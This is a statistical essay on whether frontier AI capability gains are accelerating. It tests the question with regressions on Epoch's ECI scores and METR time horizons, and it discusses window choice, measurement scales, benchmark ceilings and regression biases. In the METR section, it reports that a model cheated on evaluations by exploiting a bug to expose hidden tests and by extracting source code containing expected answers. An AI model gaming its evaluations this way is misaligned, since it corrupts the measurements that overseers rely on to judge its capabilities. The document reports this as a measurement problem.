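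Shifting every boundary by the same number of months is a fairer test, since it doesn't single out one date. The table shows the regression for all six half-year calendars, with boundaries on the 15th of the month and standard errors in brackets. Only the March and September calendar ends late enough to include Astra. It has seven windows, and the others have six.

| Boundaries | Last window ends | All windows since 2023 | Last four windows |
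|---|---|---|---|
| March and September | September 2026 | 0.18 (0.12) | 0.11 (0.04) |
| April and October | April 2026 | 0.20 (0.16) | −0.07 (0.09) |
| May and November | May 2026 | 0.22 (0.19) | −0.02 (0.26) |
| June and December | June 2026 | 0.17 (0.14) | −0.06 (0.09) |
| July and January | July 2026 | 0.10 (0.17) | −0.21 (0.16) |
| August and February | August 2026 | 0.07 (0.16) | −0.25 (0.07) |

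Over the whole record, all six calendars give a positive slope, but none of the slopes is clearly different from zero. The calendars' agreement on the sign may partly reflect the slow first year they all share.

Of the six calendars, only the March and September one has a positive slope over the last four windows. Its four windows begin three days after o1-mini came out, so its starting capability already includes the jump to reasoning models. In the other five calendars, the jump falls inside the earliest of the four windows and counts as a large gain from a low start. Adding the window from March to September 2024 makes the jump count as a gain in the March and September calendar too, and its slope is then also just below zero.

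So the sign of the recent slope depends on whether the regression includes a single release. Leaving out the jump to reasoning models and looking at what happened afterwards makes sense if the jump was a one-off. But if it was an ordinary product of research, perhaps with help from earlier models, leaving it out removes the largest gain made by one of the weaker starting models. We can't tell from the dates alone which is right.

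Twelve-month windows are no steadier. When the windows start in September, the gains are 10.5, 13.4 and 17.0 points, which fit a line almost exactly, with a slope of 0.275 and a standard error of 0.002. That close fit is misleading on its own, because it disappears when the windows start in March. The gains are then 0.3, 16.2 and 15.9 points, and the slope is 0.48 with a standard error of 0.83. When the windows start in June, the gains are 2.6, 18.7 and 15.0 points.

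The September years look smooth because the first one happens to combine the second half of GPT-4's lead with the release of o1-mini. The March years put nearly all of GPT-4's lead in the first year and both o1-mini and o1 in the second. There is no reason to prefer either starting month, so the near-perfect fit with September years is luck.

The result is less sensitive to dates if the record rises gradually instead of in steps. In one version of its data, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records, so a release near a boundary no longer moves a whole jump from one window to another. With this method, the last four windows give a slope of 0.05 (standard error 0.09) for the March and September calendar and −0.02 (0.11) for the August and February calendar, which previously had the most negative slope. The two slopes roughly agree, and neither shows gains changing with starting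 capability since late 2024.

That agrees with the straight line Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models. Extended to 3 September 2026, the line predicted a record of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 1.7 points above the line, well inside the interval.

However, interpolation bases the score on a given day partly on a model that nobody outside the company could use yet, so the score no longer matches the definition of starting capability as the best model available. The interpolated score may be closer to what researchers inside the company had.

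### How long should a window be?

A window should be long enough for researchers to start using a model, for their work to improve, and for the results to appear in a released successor. This whole interval is the delay in Burtsev's model. If windows are much shorter than the delay, the models that helped produce a gain were in use well before the window opened.

The public record gives only hints about the delay. Astra's training data end on 30 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and OpenAI released it about four months later. This gap excludes the months of earlier research, so the full delay for a new flagship model is probably longer. Improvements that don't require new pretraining can arrive faster, and a better coding assistant may help within days.

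Three-month windows would double the number of observations to 14, but they are probably too short for a new generation of models, and release timing affects them more. Four of the 14 have a gain of exactly zero, including the one from September to December 2024, which closed two days before o1 came out. With boundaries in March, June, September and December, the slope is 0.084 per three months, with a standard error of 0.050. That corresponds to about 0.17 per half-year, so it adds no new information about the size of the effect.

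A twelve-month window is long enough for most delays, but it leaves only three complete windows. It also makes the cause harder to identify, because the frontier now moves about 14 points in a year, and much of the help in the second half of a window may come from models released during the first. Slopes from windows of different lengths aren't directly comparable. If gains compound, a slope of 0.112 per half-year becomes about 0.24 per year, since 1.112 squared is about 1.24.

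Six months is a fair compromise. Epoch AI chose the same horizon for its main test because it wanted to forecast meaningfully far ahead without using up its short record.

If the delay is around six months, we can allow for it by regressing each gain on the best score six months before the window opened. With March and September boundaries, this leaves six windows and gives a slope of 0.14 (standard error 0.15). Without the window from September 2023 to March 2024, in which GPT-4 still led almost to the end, the slope falls to 0.02 (0.08). The lag makes little difference because GPT-4's year also dominates the lagged regression.

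### Measuring from one record to the next

A release can fall just outside the boundary of a calendar window. Running each window from one record-setting model to the next avoids this problem because the releases set the boundaries. There have been 18 such steps from GPT-4 to Astra.

The average step is 2.3 points. A regression of step size on starting capability gives a slope of 0.000, with a standard error of 0.037. Despite its apparent precision, this null result is almost no evidence about the speed of progress, because the steps take different amounts of time. Suppose companies release a model whenever it beats the last one by two or three points. Step sizes would then stay the same however fast research went, and any acceleration would appear only as shorter gaps between releases.

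Dividing each step's gain by its duration accounts for time, but the resulting speeds are very noisy. They range from 0.3 points a year for the period when GPT-4 led to 55 points a year for the step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, which was 2.4 points in 16 days. Regressing these speeds on starting capability gives a slope of about 0.08 per half-year, with a standard error of 0.14. The regression gives a two-week step the same weight as GPT-4's year in the lead, which helps explain why that slow year matters less here than in the calendar windows.

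The list of record-setting models changed between Epoch AI's July and September tables. In the July table, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so it never held the record. In the September table, it scored 162.5 against 161.7 and joined the list. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that some leads ended on differences well within the margin of error.

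Successive record-holders are also often not descended from one another. In 10 of the 18 steps, the new leader came from a different company than the old one. Anthropic's researchers could use the public version of GPT-5.5 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 probably benefited more from Anthropic's own earlier models. A sequence of one company's models would track the feedback more closely, but it would include fewer releases and miss whatever spreads between companies.

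### Release dates and earlier internal use

Companies use their models before releasing them, so the best public model on the first day of a window may be weaker than the one researchers were already using. For example, Epoch AI's July table dates the release of OpenAI's o1 to 17 December 2024 and the publication of o3 to 20 December, although outside developers got access to o3 only in April 2025. If o1 helped to build o3, nearly all of that help came before o1's public release.

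A constant head start would do little harm to the estimate. If every model spent four months in internal use before release, the internal record would be the public record moved four months earlier. Its gains and starting capabilities would match those of a public series with boundaries four months later, which is just another row in the table of calendars, with the same uncertainty as before.

Public gains can misrepresent the pace of research when the delay between a model's first internal use and its release changes. Suppose that the best internal model improves by a steady 14 points a year, and that over two years companies cut this delay from six months to two. The public record would then include an extra four months of progress, so it would rise by almost 33 points instead of 28. Windows from those two years would show larger gains than earlier windows and start from better models,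 so the slope would be positive even though research had not sped up. If companies instead held their models back for longer, perhaps for more safety testing, the public record could hide a real acceleration.

Dating o3 by its December announcement instead of its April release gives some idea of the size of the problem. The best score on 15 March 2025 rises from 142.7 to 147.1. The gain in the window before that date rises from 6.0 to 10.4, and the gain in the window after it falls from 7.3 to 2.9. The slope for the last four windows changes from 0.11 to −0.07, and its standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.25. This estimate is rough because Epoch's score is for the April version, and the December version may have been weaker.

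Most models have no announcement date to use, but training data can set a limit. Astra's training data runs to the end of April 2026, so OpenAI can't have used the finished model for much more than four months before releasing it. Earlier versions of a model are harder to date. Epoch's July table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score or a date.

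## How the choice of capability measure changes the answer

All the slopes from the public record so far are in ECI points. A different measure could rank the models in the same order and still give a slope with the opposite sign.

### One history, several slopes

Suppose the time horizon of the best model doubles every six months, from 10 minutes to 20, 40 and 80. Measured in minutes, the gains are 10, 20 and 40. Each gain equals the starting capability, so the regression slope is 1, which looks like strong compounding. If we measure the same growth in doublings, every gain is 1, so the slope is 0.

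The same problem arises with real models. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That is twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Measured in hours, this gain was as large as all earlier progress in language models combined, but it was one of about ten doublings since GPT-3.5, whose horizon was about 30 seconds.

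A single series of numbers can even produce all three signs:

| Scale | Scores | Gains | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 | 7, 19, 37, 61 | 0.82 |
| Cube roots | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Doublings (logarithms to base 2) | 0, 3, 4.8, 6, 7 | 3, 1.8, 1.2, 1.0 | −0.34 |

Any record that keeps rising has some scale on which all its gains are equal. Doubling every score or adding 100 to it doesn't change the slope, which is measured in points of gain per point of starting capability. But stretching one part of the scale more than another, as a logarithm does, can change the slope.

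The sign of the slope is therefore informative only on a scale where we can justify treating steps as equal without relying on the capability data itself. The best candidate is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, because halving the compute a model needs saves the same share of the budget from any starting point. Cunningham and colleagues use this scale to define self-sustaining acceleration, which in their model is a rise in the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year, regressing one-year gains on starting efficiency would give a slope of 2 in raw units. In logarithms the slope would be 0, which is correct because the growth rate is constant.

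Nobody outside the companies can calculate a released model's algorithmic efficiency, because the calculation requires the model's training compute, and public estimates of that have been uncertain since 2024. A single number also can't describe efficiency, since it has grown faster for large models than for small ones.

Doublings of the time horizon are harder to defend as equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of that easy stretch early, between GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and o1 at 40. The doublings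 of 2023 and 2024 therefore took less improvement in capability than later ones, so a slope measured in doublings over the whole record is probably too low.

### Where ECI points get their meaning

The ECI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

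expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability (its ECI). D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50%. α is the benchmark's steepness, which sets how quickly the expected score rises with ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML's steepness is 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steepness of 0.21, it needs about 13.

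Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and steepnesses together from the table of benchmark scores. It uses no information about release dates, companies or compute, so the method doesn't push the index towards a steady rise. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI.

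Epoch AI sets the units by scaling the fitted scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Other anchor values would change every score but not the regression slope. The shape of the curve in the formula does matter, because a different shape would have stretched the scale differently. With this curve, one ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (its expected score divided by its shortfall from a perfect score) by the same factor anywhere on the scale, about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Equal steps therefore have a definite meaning, but a statistical one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using this kind of scale to detect rapid accelerations, which only works if the curve is about right.

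Two comparisons with outside measures support the ECI scale. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, then each point corresponds to about 17% more compute at any level, so equal steps in points are equal factors of compute, as the growth model requires. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that when the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that holds, the slope is the same in ECI points as in doublings. If the record rose by a steady 14 points a year, the slope would be 0 on both scales, but about 1.6 if the time horizon were measured in minutes and gains were taken over half-year windows. Fithian's result suggests that the correspondence between points and doublings can't hold everywhere, at least if ECI points are equal steps of difficulty.

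Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so new results can change old scores. If a strong new model does worse on one benchmark than its other results would predict, the fit may raise that benchmark's difficulty, which raises the scores of older models tested on it. Stretching the whole scale evenly wouldn't affect the slope, but actual revisions are uneven, like the one to GPT-5.4 Pro's score that broke the pattern in the last four windows. It is therefore safest to take every score from the same edition of the table.

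Training aimed at the benchmarks is a more serious problem because it could bias the slope in one direction. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimize for certain benchmarks and that the index will overestimate some models as a result. It runs many tests itself, which helps against developers who publish only their best scores but not against those who train for the benchmarks. If such training has become more common, recent scores are inflated more than early ones, and the slope is too high.

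### What a ceiling does to the slope

A score on a single benchmark can't exceed 100%, so a model that starts a window at 94% can gain at most 6 percentage points. Score gains have to shrink near the maximum, however fast the models are improving. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

The table below shows the best ECI score at each half-year boundary since September 2024, and the WeirdML and ARC-AGI scores that the formula predicts for the same models from their ECI scores.

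| Boundary | Best ECI score | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 136.6 | 33% | 14% |
| March 2025 | 142.7 | 45% | 36% |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 59% | 72% |
| March 2026 | 158.6 | 74% | 94% |
| September 2026 | 167.0 | 85% | 99% |
| **Slope over the four windows** | **0.11** | **−0.02** | **−0.25** |

Every column uses the same models and dates. On ARC-AGI, better models appear to bring smaller gains, while on WeirdML there is no visible relationship. The expected gains on ARC-AGI are 22, 36, 22 and 5 percentage points. They rise at first because the puzzles were too hard for o1-mini, which distorts the low end of the range and pushes the slope up. They then fall sharply. GPT-6 Astra scores about 99%, so ARC-AGI is saturated, and no company can improve on that score by more than about one percentage point.

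The ECI has no maximum score, but it needs benchmarks that are still hard for the best models. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, a score of 99% gives an estimate of a model's ability that is about five times less precise than a score of 50% on the same benchmark. When the best models score near the maximum on most benchmarks, their ECI scores depend largely on the few hard ones.

### METR's suite runs out of long tasks

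METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate against the time humans take to complete each task. This requires some tasks long enough that the model usually fails them.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the following month, the suite had too few hard tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. The model solved some of the hardest ones, and METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

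In June METR (2026) ran into a further problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it exploited a bug to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
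|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The lowest and highest readings are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the same pace. METR did not regard any of the readings as robust. It judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable in a risk assessment, but it means the judgement can't be evidence about whether the trend has changed.

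METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand source, reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

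Human completion times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR's analysis treats the time for each task as exact, even when few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring for the regression. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds the same number of doublings to each, so it cancels out when gains are calculated.

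An error that grows with task length would bias the slope. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, their times would be too short, and so would the horizons of the best models, which would make the slope too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### Which capability should predict the gain?

In the regression, starting capability stands for the help that models give to AI research. Ideally it would measure exactly that. The gain can be in something broader, so somebody interested in general progress could fit

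gain in general capability = a + b × starting research capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which affect economic output. Only narrow capabilities have to feed back for algorithms to improve ever faster. Broad capabilities might keep improving at their old pace, for instance if existing methods can surpass people at optimizing algorithms but other practical work needs data that nobody has. An index of broad capability would then show a slope near zero even while AI research was accelerating.

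An index of benchmarks is probably narrower than it looks, though, because most benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could extend to whatever is easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in those two fields to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, where success is slow to confirm.

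METR's November update included tasks of this harder kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Rodriguez similarly limits METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic to tasks that are easy to measure.

Developers could also target a measure deliberately. As *How to game the METR plot* points out, a public appendix describes the tasks behind much of METR's chart. Most of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering. A company could buy training data for these kinds of work and lengthen its model's time horizon without similar gains elsewhere. The effect on the regression would depend on the kind of work, because practice at machine-learning engineering might speed up AI research, while practice at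 cybersecurity challenges would probably help less.

Research ability also varies by task, which matters because better monitoring of training runs does little to speed up a project that is stuck on the code. OpenAI reports in its November update to *Research acceleration* that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

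Some existing measures come closer to research ability than the general ECI does. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. METR has also tried an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which models and people get equal value. Above that budget, people are cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test. METR gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, and compared what models and people spend for the same improvement.

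The estimates ran from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 when humans do the work, but calls this figure very uncertain. A speedup is a direct gain in algorithmic efficiency, so this test is unusually relevant, but one small training run is a narrow sample of AI research.

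At the opposite extreme, OpenAI published the *perplexity* of its base models over time as a possible way to track progress, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is closely related to the predictive accuracy that researchers use to estimate algorithmic efficiency. But a base model hasn't had the later training that makes it useful as a research agent, and some unpredictability in text will always remain.

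### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam's case against an intelligence explosion now includes a comparison of benchmarks with company records, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimated METR's 80% horizon for current models using the rule that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling. On real tasks inside the companies, agents succeeded 80% of the time when tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His benchmark estimates were roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure for OpenAI already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

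METR doesn't appear to have answered Naam directly, but its earlier statements explain part of the gap. Naam acknowledges METR's estimate that an expert in the relevant field could do its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed. In January METR (2026) also warned that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, with those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This makes a 33-fold gap between two different sets of tasks less surprising.

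METR's original paper listed several ways its tasks differ from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong for AI research, much of which is software work, but the differences make METR's horizon a poor estimate of how long an agent can work in a real project.

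A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons wouldn't affect the slope. If horizons in real work were always 33 times shorter, every horizon would be five doublings lower, but the gains would stay the same. A gap that widens as models improve would lower the slope for real work, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

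OpenAI's figures suggest that the pace depends on the success rate chosen. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit a METR-style curve through the two points for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months. At that success rate, progress on real work looks nearly as fast as progress on the benchmark. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% values are rough, because they extend the curves far below the shortest of these tasks, but they agree with Naam's claim of slow growth.

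For AI research, the right success rate depends on how easily people can spot and repair a failure. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if checking its work takes a few minutes, but much less useful if a mistake surfaces only after an expensive training run. Researchers will probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in company records. A fixed suite of tasks avoids this problem.

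With public data, the most sensible choice is probably to measure the gain in ECI points and the starting capability with the ECI for software engineering, then repeat the regression with doublings of METR's time horizon. A result that changes sign between the two regressions deserves little confidence.

| Measure | Meaning of equal steps | Ceiling | Main errors | Relevance to AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
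| Accuracy on one benchmark | None that holds along the whole range | 100%, often within one to three years | Distortion near both ends of the range | Depends on the benchmark |
| General ECI | Equal factors in the odds of success; roughly equal factors of training compute | No maximum, but needs new hard benchmarks | Intervals of several points; old scores move | Moderate; favours checkable tasks |
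| ECI for software engineering | As for the general ECI | As for the general ECI | Probably larger, with fewer benchmarks | Higher, though research is more than coding |
| METR's time horizon, in doublings | Equal factors of human time, which are not equal steps of difficulty | Old suite ran out in early 2026; METR has added longer tasks | About a factor of two each way, and more near the ceiling | High for engineering, low for judgement |
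| Success on a company's real research tasks | Depends on the success rate chosen | 100% at each task length | Mix of tasks changes; outsiders can't check | Very high |
| Expenditure horizon | Equal amounts of money | The fastest possible training run | Very uncertain human costs | High, but for one small problem |
| Perplexity of base models | Can be converted into training compute | The unpredictability of text | Ignores later training | Indirect |
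| Algorithmic efficiency | Equal factors of compute saved | None known overall | Uncertain compute estimates since 2024 | A result of research, so better suited to measuring the gain |

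## What a handful of model releases can and cannot show

Even with a better measure of capability, the regression would have very few observations, because the public record since GPT-4 covers only seven half-year windows. Each gain is also calculated by subtracting the starting score that is supposed to predict it. Doctors and economists have run regressions of this form for decades and have made many mistakes with them. Some of those mistakes would barely change the result for AI models, but others would reverse it.

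### An error in the starting score counts twice

If the best model's score on the first day of a window is 2 points too high, the measured starting capability is 2 points too high and the measured gain is 2 points too low. Random errors in that score therefore produce a negative relationship between starting capability and gain even when none exists.

Let r be the share of the variance in starting scores that reflects real differences between models. If the errors at the start and end of a window are independent, then in a large sample the estimate tends towards

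estimated slope = r × b − (1 − r)

where b is the true slope. If the scores were pure noise, r would be 0 and the estimated slope would be −1, since a high score would on average be followed by a fall back to the mean.

The size of the bias depends on how widely the starting scores are spread. An error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points has a variance of 2.25. The starting scores in the seven windows have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so 1 − r is 2.25/169, and the bias is about −0.01 if b is zero. If the starting scores covered only about a year of progress at the current pace, their standard deviation would be 4 points, 1 − r would be 2.25/16, and the bias would be about −0.14, which is enough to hide a true slope of 0.16.

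An error of 1.5 points corresponds to a 90% interval about 5 points wide. GPT-4's interval is nearly twice as wide. If every score had errors that large, the two biases would be −0.05 and −0.49. The actual biases are probably closer to zero, because some errors are shared between models and cancel out in the gains.

A correction exists if the size of the error is known. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe a method by Blomqvist that turns the formula around:

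corrected slope = (estimated slope + k) / (1 − k), with k = 1 − r

Correcting for an error of 1.5 points raises the slope over all seven windows from 0.178 to 0.194 and the slope over the last four from 0.11 to 0.14. If the error were 3 points, the corrected slope over the last four would be 0.24, so the correction is only as reliable as the estimate of the error.

The formula also describes the average effect of all possible errors, and a particular error can have the opposite effect. For example, if GPT-4's score is 2 points too high, correcting it lowers the seven-window slope from 0.178 to 0.158.

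### Blood pressure, rich countries and poor countries

In many trials of drugs for high blood pressure, the patients with the highest initial readings improved most, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better in those patients. According to Chiolero and colleagues, the pattern disappeared in a more appropriate analysis. Some patients had high initial readings partly by chance, and their next readings would have been lower even without the drug.

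The same paper includes simulations of children's body mass index, in which heavier children do gain more. The values the researchers chose imply a true slope of 0.5 over five years. In their scenario with large measurement errors, r is 0.5, so the formula gives an estimate of −0.25. Each simulation had 500 children, which shows that a larger sample doesn't remove this bias.

In 1962 the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed comparing the change with the average of the first and last measurements. If the two measurements have equal-sized errors, the error in their difference is uncorrelated with the error in their average. But Oldham's method relates the change to the level halfway through the period instead of the level at the start. The dispute has continued in stroke medicine, over whether patients recover a fixed proportion of what they have lost. *Arguments for the biological and predictive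 relevance of the proportional recovery rule* points out that if scores before and after recovery are unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between initial score and change is −0.71, so zero is the wrong value to test against.

Economists call the mistake *Galton's fallacy*, after Francis Galton, who noticed that the sons of tall fathers tended to be shorter than their fathers. The fathers of tall sons also tended to be shorter than their sons, so heights weren't converging on the average. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) recalls a 1930s book, *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, which grouped firms by their size in the first year and found that the groups became more alike. Harold Hotelling replied that grouping them by size in the last year would have made them appear to diverge.

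Friedman found the same flaw in evidence that poor countries catch up with rich ones. In a chart of 16 industrialized countries, those with lower productivity in 1950 grew faster from 1950 to 1979. When he plotted growth against productivity in 1979 instead, the relationship disappeared except for Japan and the United States. He still thought the countries had converged, because the spread of productivity among them had shrunk. *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* (Quah, 1993) proves that a regression of growth on initial income can give a slope of either sign while the distribution of incomes stays the same.

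A single record of the best AI score has no spread between companies to examine, though the problem returns when researchers compare several laboratories. But Friedman's other remedy does work here. He and Anna Schwartz reported lower and upper limits by running a regression in both directions. For AI scores, this means predicting the starting score from the final score and converting the result back into a slope. If measurement error is the only problem, the true slope lies between the two answers:

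| Windows | Gain predicted from the starting score | Limit from the reversed regression |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| The five from March 2024 | −0.019 | −0.004 |
| The four from September 2024 | 0.112 | 0.115 |

The range between the limits is much narrower than the confidence intervals, so measurement error accounts for little of the uncertainty in this record.

Another way to avoid the bias is to measure starting capability separately from the score used for the gain. Chiolero and colleagues describe doing this with a repeated measurement taken close in time to the first. An error in the separate measurement doesn't enter the gain, so it only pulls the slope towards zero. This is another reason to use the ECI for software engineering as the starting capability and the general ECI for the gain, although the two indices probably share some benchmarks and therefore some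 errors.

Putting both scores into the regression would bring the problem back. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* re-analysed a study in which young people with better vocabularies seemed to improve more at reasoning, and those better at reasoning seemed to improve more at vocabulary. The original researchers took this as support for a theory that abilities help each other grow. But the re-analysis shows that such an effect can appear without any true change if the regression includes the outcome's initial value. Including a noisy general score and a research score could likewise make AI abilities seem to help each other grow when they don't.

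### The record keeps lucky scores

Measurement error makes the record score too high on average, because a score that is too high stands until another model beats it, while one that is too low is soon replaced. The error is larger when several companies have models of about the same quality. With errors of 1.5 points, the higher of two scores for equally good models is on average about 0.8 points too high, and the highest of five is about 1.7 points too high.

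An excess that stayed constant, or grew in proportion to the score, wouldn't affect the slope. But a jump in the number of close competitors can change the slope in either direction, depending on when it happens. If it happened at the end of the last window, it would add 1.7 points to that window's gain and about 0.035 to the seven-window slope. If it happened between March and September 2024, it would add to the gain in a window that started with a weak model, and lower the slope by about 0.02.

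### A test that economists use to find bubbles

Economists call the regression of a gain on the starting score the *Dickey–Fuller regression*. They normally use it to test whether a series such as national income returns to a fixed level after a shock, in which case b is negative. If b is zero, the series has a *unit root*, so shocks change its level permanently. If b is positive, the series is explosive, because each rise makes the next one larger.

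The regression has a well-known downward bias when a series has a unit root and no tendency to rise. Such a series wanders at random, and within a short record it falls after its highest point. In the regression, that fall looks like a pull back towards the average. The bias is about −4 divided by the number of periods, so with seven windows the estimated slope would be around −0.57 when the true slope is zero.

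The ECI record gained an average of 5.8 points per window, against random variation of about 4 points. Economists call a steady average change *drift*. With this much drift, most of the variation in starting scores comes from the steady rise, and the bias shrinks to about −0.03, so the regression doesn't begin with an error of half a point. West (1988) proved in *Asymptotic Normality, When Regressors Have a Unit Root* that the usual standard errors and normal distribution are valid in large samples if the average change isn't zero, but seven windows are not a large sample.

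Adding calendar time as a second predictor, to account for everything else that grows steadily, brings the bias back. It removes the steady rise from the starting scores and leaves only their random departures from a straight line. Sims, Stock and Watson (1990) give a general rule for which coefficient estimates in such regressions are approximately normally distributed in large samples, and the coefficient on a wandering series with its trend removed isn't among them.

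In the ECI record, adding calendar time to the regression changes the slope from 0.18 to −0.60, with a standard error of 0.24. The negative slope is no evidence that better models slow progress, because a regression on seven windows with a time trend would on average give a slope close to −1 even if starting capability had no effect and gains varied at random.

Researchers who study financial bubbles test for a positive b instead of a negative one. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, regress price changes on earlier prices over every stretch of the data above a minimum length. They divide each stretch's slope by its standard error and compare the largest ratio with the largest ratios from simulated random walks without bubbles. They applied this test to 1,680 months of American share prices relative to dividends and found the boom before the 1929 crash and the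 dot-com bubble, among other episodes.

The method would suit the AI question if there were enough data. Its published thresholds start at 100 observations. *Rational Bubbles* (Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola, 2023) recommends that each regression cover at least a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the sample, where T is the number of observations. With seven windows, that is 69% of the sample, or about five windows, so the test would consist of six regressions on nearly the same data. Monthly scores would supply more observations, but the record score changed only 18 times in 42 months, so the change was zero in at least 24 of them.

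The result also depends on how much drift the test allows for. *Specification Sensitivity in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Explosive Behaviour* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2014) examined the Nasdaq share index, whose largest ratio was 2.56. For the index to count as explosive at the 10% level, the ratio had to exceed 1.23 if shares normally have negligible drift, but 2.58 if they have strong drift. The paper rejected the assumption of strong drift because it implied absurdly high average returns on shares.

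AI scores rose throughout the record except while GPT-4 led, so strong drift is the realistic assumption. The slope across the seven windows is 1.5 times its standard error. The standard tables for a series without drift put the 5% threshold for explosive growth at about 0, which would make this look like overwhelming evidence. With drift and only seven windows, the threshold is about 2.0, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

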